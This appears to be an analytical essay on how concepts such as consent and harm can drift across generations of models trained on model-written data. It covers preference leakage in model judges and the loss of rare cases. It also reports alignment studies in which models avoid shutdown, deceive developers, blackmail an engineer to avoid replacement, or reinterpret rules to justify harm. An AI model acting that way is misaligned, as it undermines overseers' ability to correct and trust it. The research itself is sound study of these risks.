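Suppose a parish council wants to publish a photograph of a villager who never replied to its letter asking for permission. A first model advises against it, because silence is not consent. A few generations later, a model trained on its predecessors' advice tells the council to go ahead. Whether the later model is worse depends on what "consent" is supposed to refer to.

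Suppose it tracks people's judgements. Then the later advice is wrong if people would still object, and the council could find out by asking them. The earlier advice would become stale if most villagers came to treat silence as agreement, just as "31 pupils" became stale when the school closed. Anyone who holds this view also has to specify whose judgements count, since the villagers and a crowd worker in another country may disagree.

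If the concept tracks a written standard, advice is correct when it fits the text. Suppose the council's rules require a signed form. The later advice is then wrong even if every villager has come to agree with it, and the earlier advice goes out of date only when the council changes its rules. This kind of drift is the easiest to detect, although someone still has to interpret the text in cases its writers did not foresee.

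Some philosophers hold that there are moral facts, which don't depend on what anyone thinks or has written. On this view, a lineage of models could copy people's judgements perfectly and still be wrong, just as the gazetteer and all its readers could be wrong about the arches. Departing from the human labels could even be an improvement. But there is no agreed way to check moral facts independently, so nobody could directly measure whether a lineage was drifting towards or away from them.

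When Askell and colleagues write about good values, they don't mean a fixed set of correct ones, and they expect that some of their current thinking may look "perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". Their constitution can be wrong about ethics only if there is some standard outside it, so when they ask Claude to be ethical, they seem to mean more than following the document. However, one of Anthropic's tests scores whether an action violates the letter or spirit of the constitution. A model could do well on this test and still share any mistakes the constitution contains.

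Concepts also depend on one another. Askell and colleagues define deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to, and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. If a lineage's idea of consent becomes too loose, it will miss some deception, even if the wording of its definition of deception stays the same.

Labelled examples alone often can't determine which concept a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different model-written documents. The first copy's documents attributed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie to a liking for affordable things, and the second's attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed these preferences. Afterwards the first copy preferred cheaper options in art,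 transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American positions in politics.

The same could happen with harm if nearly all the harmful requests in a dataset also contain alarming words. The labels would then fit two concepts, being harmful and sounding harmful. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests partly detected whether a request sounded harmful.

### Words that developers define for themselves

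Koch's argument that training preserves reference holds only while training continues a word's existing use, and developers sometimes give words new uses. In the constitution, being "broadly safe" means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. A model that gave a climber dangerous advice about ropes could still be broadly safe in this sense, although the advice would violate other parts of the document. The constitution also uses "liability harms" to mean harms to Anthropic that arise specifically because Claude, rather than another AI or a person, acted. This phrase has no established use in ordinary English for training to continue, so the written definition determines what it stands for.

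This becomes a problem when models or people are given examples without the definitions behind them. A student model trained only on Claude's conversations would see "safe" used in both its special and ordinary senses, with nothing to tell them apart. Crowd workers can also confuse the two senses of a word. Askell and colleagues say that by helpfulness they do not mean simply following instructions or pleasing the user. A worker who chooses the more helpful of two answers in the everyday sense may therefore pick the one that is less helpful by the constitution's definition.

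For these terms, a change from ordinary usage is not drift, but a change back to it is.

### Text that changes what it describes

Training a model on text about how AI systems behave can change what the text describes, because the model may come to behave that way. By contrast, training a model on text that gives the wrong number of arches for a bridge doesn't change the bridge.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* on models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, about 1 per cent of the training text consisted of documents written by other models, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers.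 They had generated matching documents for only some of the scenarios, about 2,800 of each type per scenario.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

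Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit persisted after every model received the same later training in safety and instruction following. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the aligned documents made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text. But the model trained on documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one after this later training, so a model does not simply resemble whatever it was trained on.

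This is strong evidence that model-written text can change how a model behaves, but weaker evidence about whether the model's idea of good conduct matches people's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test questions, including the options that counted as aligned. People influenced the questions through the articles and textbooks on AI safety that it worked from.

Kutasov and colleagues got similar results by training models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in a test where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Models also learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from the same material written as chats. But the trained models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" A model can therefore carry information about a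 written standard without fully applying it to itself.

Explaining a rule can help a model apply it as intended. In the study by Li, Wichers and colleagues, models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. One model did this in 20 per cent of cases. Adding many detailed sub-rules cut the figure to 12 per cent, and explaining the reasons behind the rules cut it to 2 per cent. A model that has copied only the wording of a rule can more easily change what the words apply to.

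### When one model judges another's student

A model can also pass its preferences to a model trained on its answers, and then favor answers that reflect them when it acts as a judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student model on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the students' answers against each other.

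Their score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Write *w* for the share of contests it wins under its own teacher and *v* for its share under the other student's teacher. The score for that student is

(w − m) / m, where m = (w + v) / 2

and the score for a pair of students is the average of their two scores. If each student wins 60 per cent of contests under its own teacher and 40 per cent under the other, the score is 20 per cent. For students based on Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the results were as follows:

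| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The second row matters most for a lineage of models, because the judge's preferences passed through one student's text into another student and still affected the verdict. The results in the last row may look better than they should because the judges were older, weaker models.

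The bias was larger for writing than for mathematics, and larger when the judges considered fairness than when they considered completeness. Alignment data mostly concerns the more subjective kind of question. The bias also increased with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. When the teachers only chose between pairs of answers instead of writing them, the score fell to 5.2 per cent.

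The teachers could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so they were not knowingly favouring them. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the score for one pair of teachers. This limits what Anthropic can conclude from its own check for favouritism, which could not detect a preference for Claude's style. The check gave Mythos 5.1 transcripts of bad behaviour and changed only the stated author, so the style of each transcript was the same under both labels. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by 0.1 points out of 10 when the label named Claude.

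The leakage score is also limited because it only compares the two judges, GPT-4o and Llama, with each other. It was close to zero, but it would also be zero if both had the same bias. Detecting a shared bias requires human judgements.

Such comparisons show that model feedback can agree with human feedback overall and still be unfair to particular models. Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses a model as judge, ranks models almost exactly as human voters do, with a correlation of 0.967. On another leaderboard, judged by GPT-4, three models related to GPT-4 ranked on average 1.33 places higher than they did with human voters. Three models are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

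### How rare cases and minority views disappear

Suppose a developer has 5,000 examples of how to handle difficult requests, and one kind of case makes up 1 in 2,000 of the source they came from. It might be a request from someone who can consent to a risk for themselves but not for the child in their care. A sample of 5,000 contains 2.5 such cases on average, and contains none with probability

(1 − 1/2000)^5000 ≈ 8%

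If each new model then learns only from 5,000 examples written by the last one, and reproduces the proportions it saw, the kind of case has about a 46 per cent chance of being absent after five rounds and about a 65 per cent chance after ten. Doubling the dataset to 10,000 examples lowers the five-round chance to 21 per cent. If the source contained 40 such kinds of case, a series of models trained on 5,000 examples each would lose about 18 of them in five rounds.

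The word "consent" would still refer to consent after the examples vanished, at least on the causal-historical theory, but the model would have lost information about where the boundaries of consent lie. It might still give the right answer by generalising from other cases, so the calculated risk that the examples vanish is not the risk that the model behaves badly.

Selection by preference can also remove views that many people hold. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer gentle comments on their essays and 40 per cent prefer blunt ones, and half of a model's comments are of each kind. For each essay, the model writes two comments, a randomly chosen person picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. If *a* is the share of gentle comments, the next share is

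a² + 2a(1 − a) × 0.6

The first term covers pairs in which both comments are gentle, and the second covers mixed pairs. The share of gentle comments rises from 50 to 74 per cent after five rounds and 89 per cent after ten, and keeps rising towards 100, although nobody's preference has changed. If 30 per cent of each round's examples came from the original half-and-half set, the share would settle at about 61 per cent.

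A developer who wants the most popular style may be content with the first result. But that result poorly represents a disagreement about whether something is harmful, because the later models' near unanimity would reflect the selection process, not people's views.

### Where model-written data can be better

Model-written data is more consistent than human labels and has better coverage. Suppose three crowd workers label each difficult example, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. Their majority label is wrong about 10 per cent of the time. A model that applies a written rule the same way every time could avoid most of these errors and explain each decision.

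Kutasov and colleagues found that careful rewriting worked better than selecting good behaviour. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 per cent of test scenarios. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, all of them checked for good behaviour by another model, reduced this only to 15 per cent. Filtering by the preference model's scores worked even less well. The team thinks the preference model was poorly calibrated for such situations. The much smaller set of rewritten advice reduced the rate to about 1 per cent, even though it contained no scenarios like those in the test.

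Model-written data also has the advantage of coverage. Tice and colleagues used millions of documents, with thousands for each scenario, which a team of writers could not easily produce. But neither experiment compared its data with an equally careful set written by people, so the results show that model-written data can work very well, but not that it works better than human-written data.

Consistency also makes a model's mistakes harder to correct. More labels help when people make independent mistakes, but asking a model again doesn't help if it gets one kind of case wrong every time. Human labels lose their independence if workers consult the same chatbot. In the example with three workers, suppose the chatbot is always wrong about this kind of case and each worker has a 30 per cent chance of using it. The majority is then right only 59 per cent of the time.

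### What developers can do

The best-supported practice is to regenerate training data from the original principles instead of from the last model's text. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer with the constitution's text in its prompt, the rate of unethical choices was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent. That step also gave Claude a second attempt at each answer, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of the second attempt from the effect of the constitution's text. Independent support comes from Li, Wichers and colleagues, who trained models on documents about a set of principles and then on example conversations. This reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Training on the conversations alone, with written-out reasoning, reduced it to 48 and 14 per cent.

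None of these experiments followed a lineage of models for several generations, so the advice for lineages is an inference, based on the same reasoning as keeping the gazetteer among the source documents. If models trained on one version of a constitution help write the next, people should also compare each new version with the original and approve every change of meaning. Examples that use special terms such as "broadly safe" should include their definitions.

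Developers should also have people judge a test set, and write new cases for it with each generation. Human judgements can reveal a bias that all the model judges share and help correct it. Using comparisons that people had already labelled, Li, Sun and colleagues measured a bias of 17.8 points in GPT-4's judgements towards its related models. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3 points, but a change to the prompt did not help.

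New cases are necessary because a model can learn the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like those in the blackmail test improved results on that test but not on a broader audit. Judgements can also go out of date. Human judges should work without chatbots and know whether to apply their own view or the written standard. Ideally some would do each, since a growing gap between the two scores would suggest that the standard needs revision.

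There is moderate evidence for choosing teachers and judges from different model families. The leakage results suggest that more distantly related models make fairer judges, and subliminal learning is usually weaker between models that started from different weights. Tice and colleagues used six models from five developers to write their documents but didn't test whether this variety helped. Different companies' models may also have learned from the same synthetic text, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

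None of this is possible without records of where the data came from. For each example, a developer should record who or what wrote the request, the answer and the label, which principles the writer was given, and which models it had learned from. This is hard to reconstruct later. A trained classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart 82 per cent of the time, but only because the researchers had labelled examples from each to train it on. Anthropic discloses that its training data includes "synthetic data generated by other models", but an outsider needs more detail than that to choose an unrelated judge.

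Rare cases need deliberate sampling, both in training and in testing. A random test set of 1,000 cases has a 39 per cent chance of including a kind of case that makes up 1 in 2,000 cases. A developer can instead set a minimum number of examples for each kind, so that none is lost through sampling, and have people write or check those examples.

Experience with Claude 4 also supports this. Its safety training was nearly all ordinary chats, and Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the lack of tool use in that training was largely responsible for the model's unethical choices when it used tools on its own. Adding descriptions of tools to the chats, even irrelevant ones, made later training work somewhat faster. But a minimum protects only the kinds of case that someone has thought to list, and chats had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chatting.
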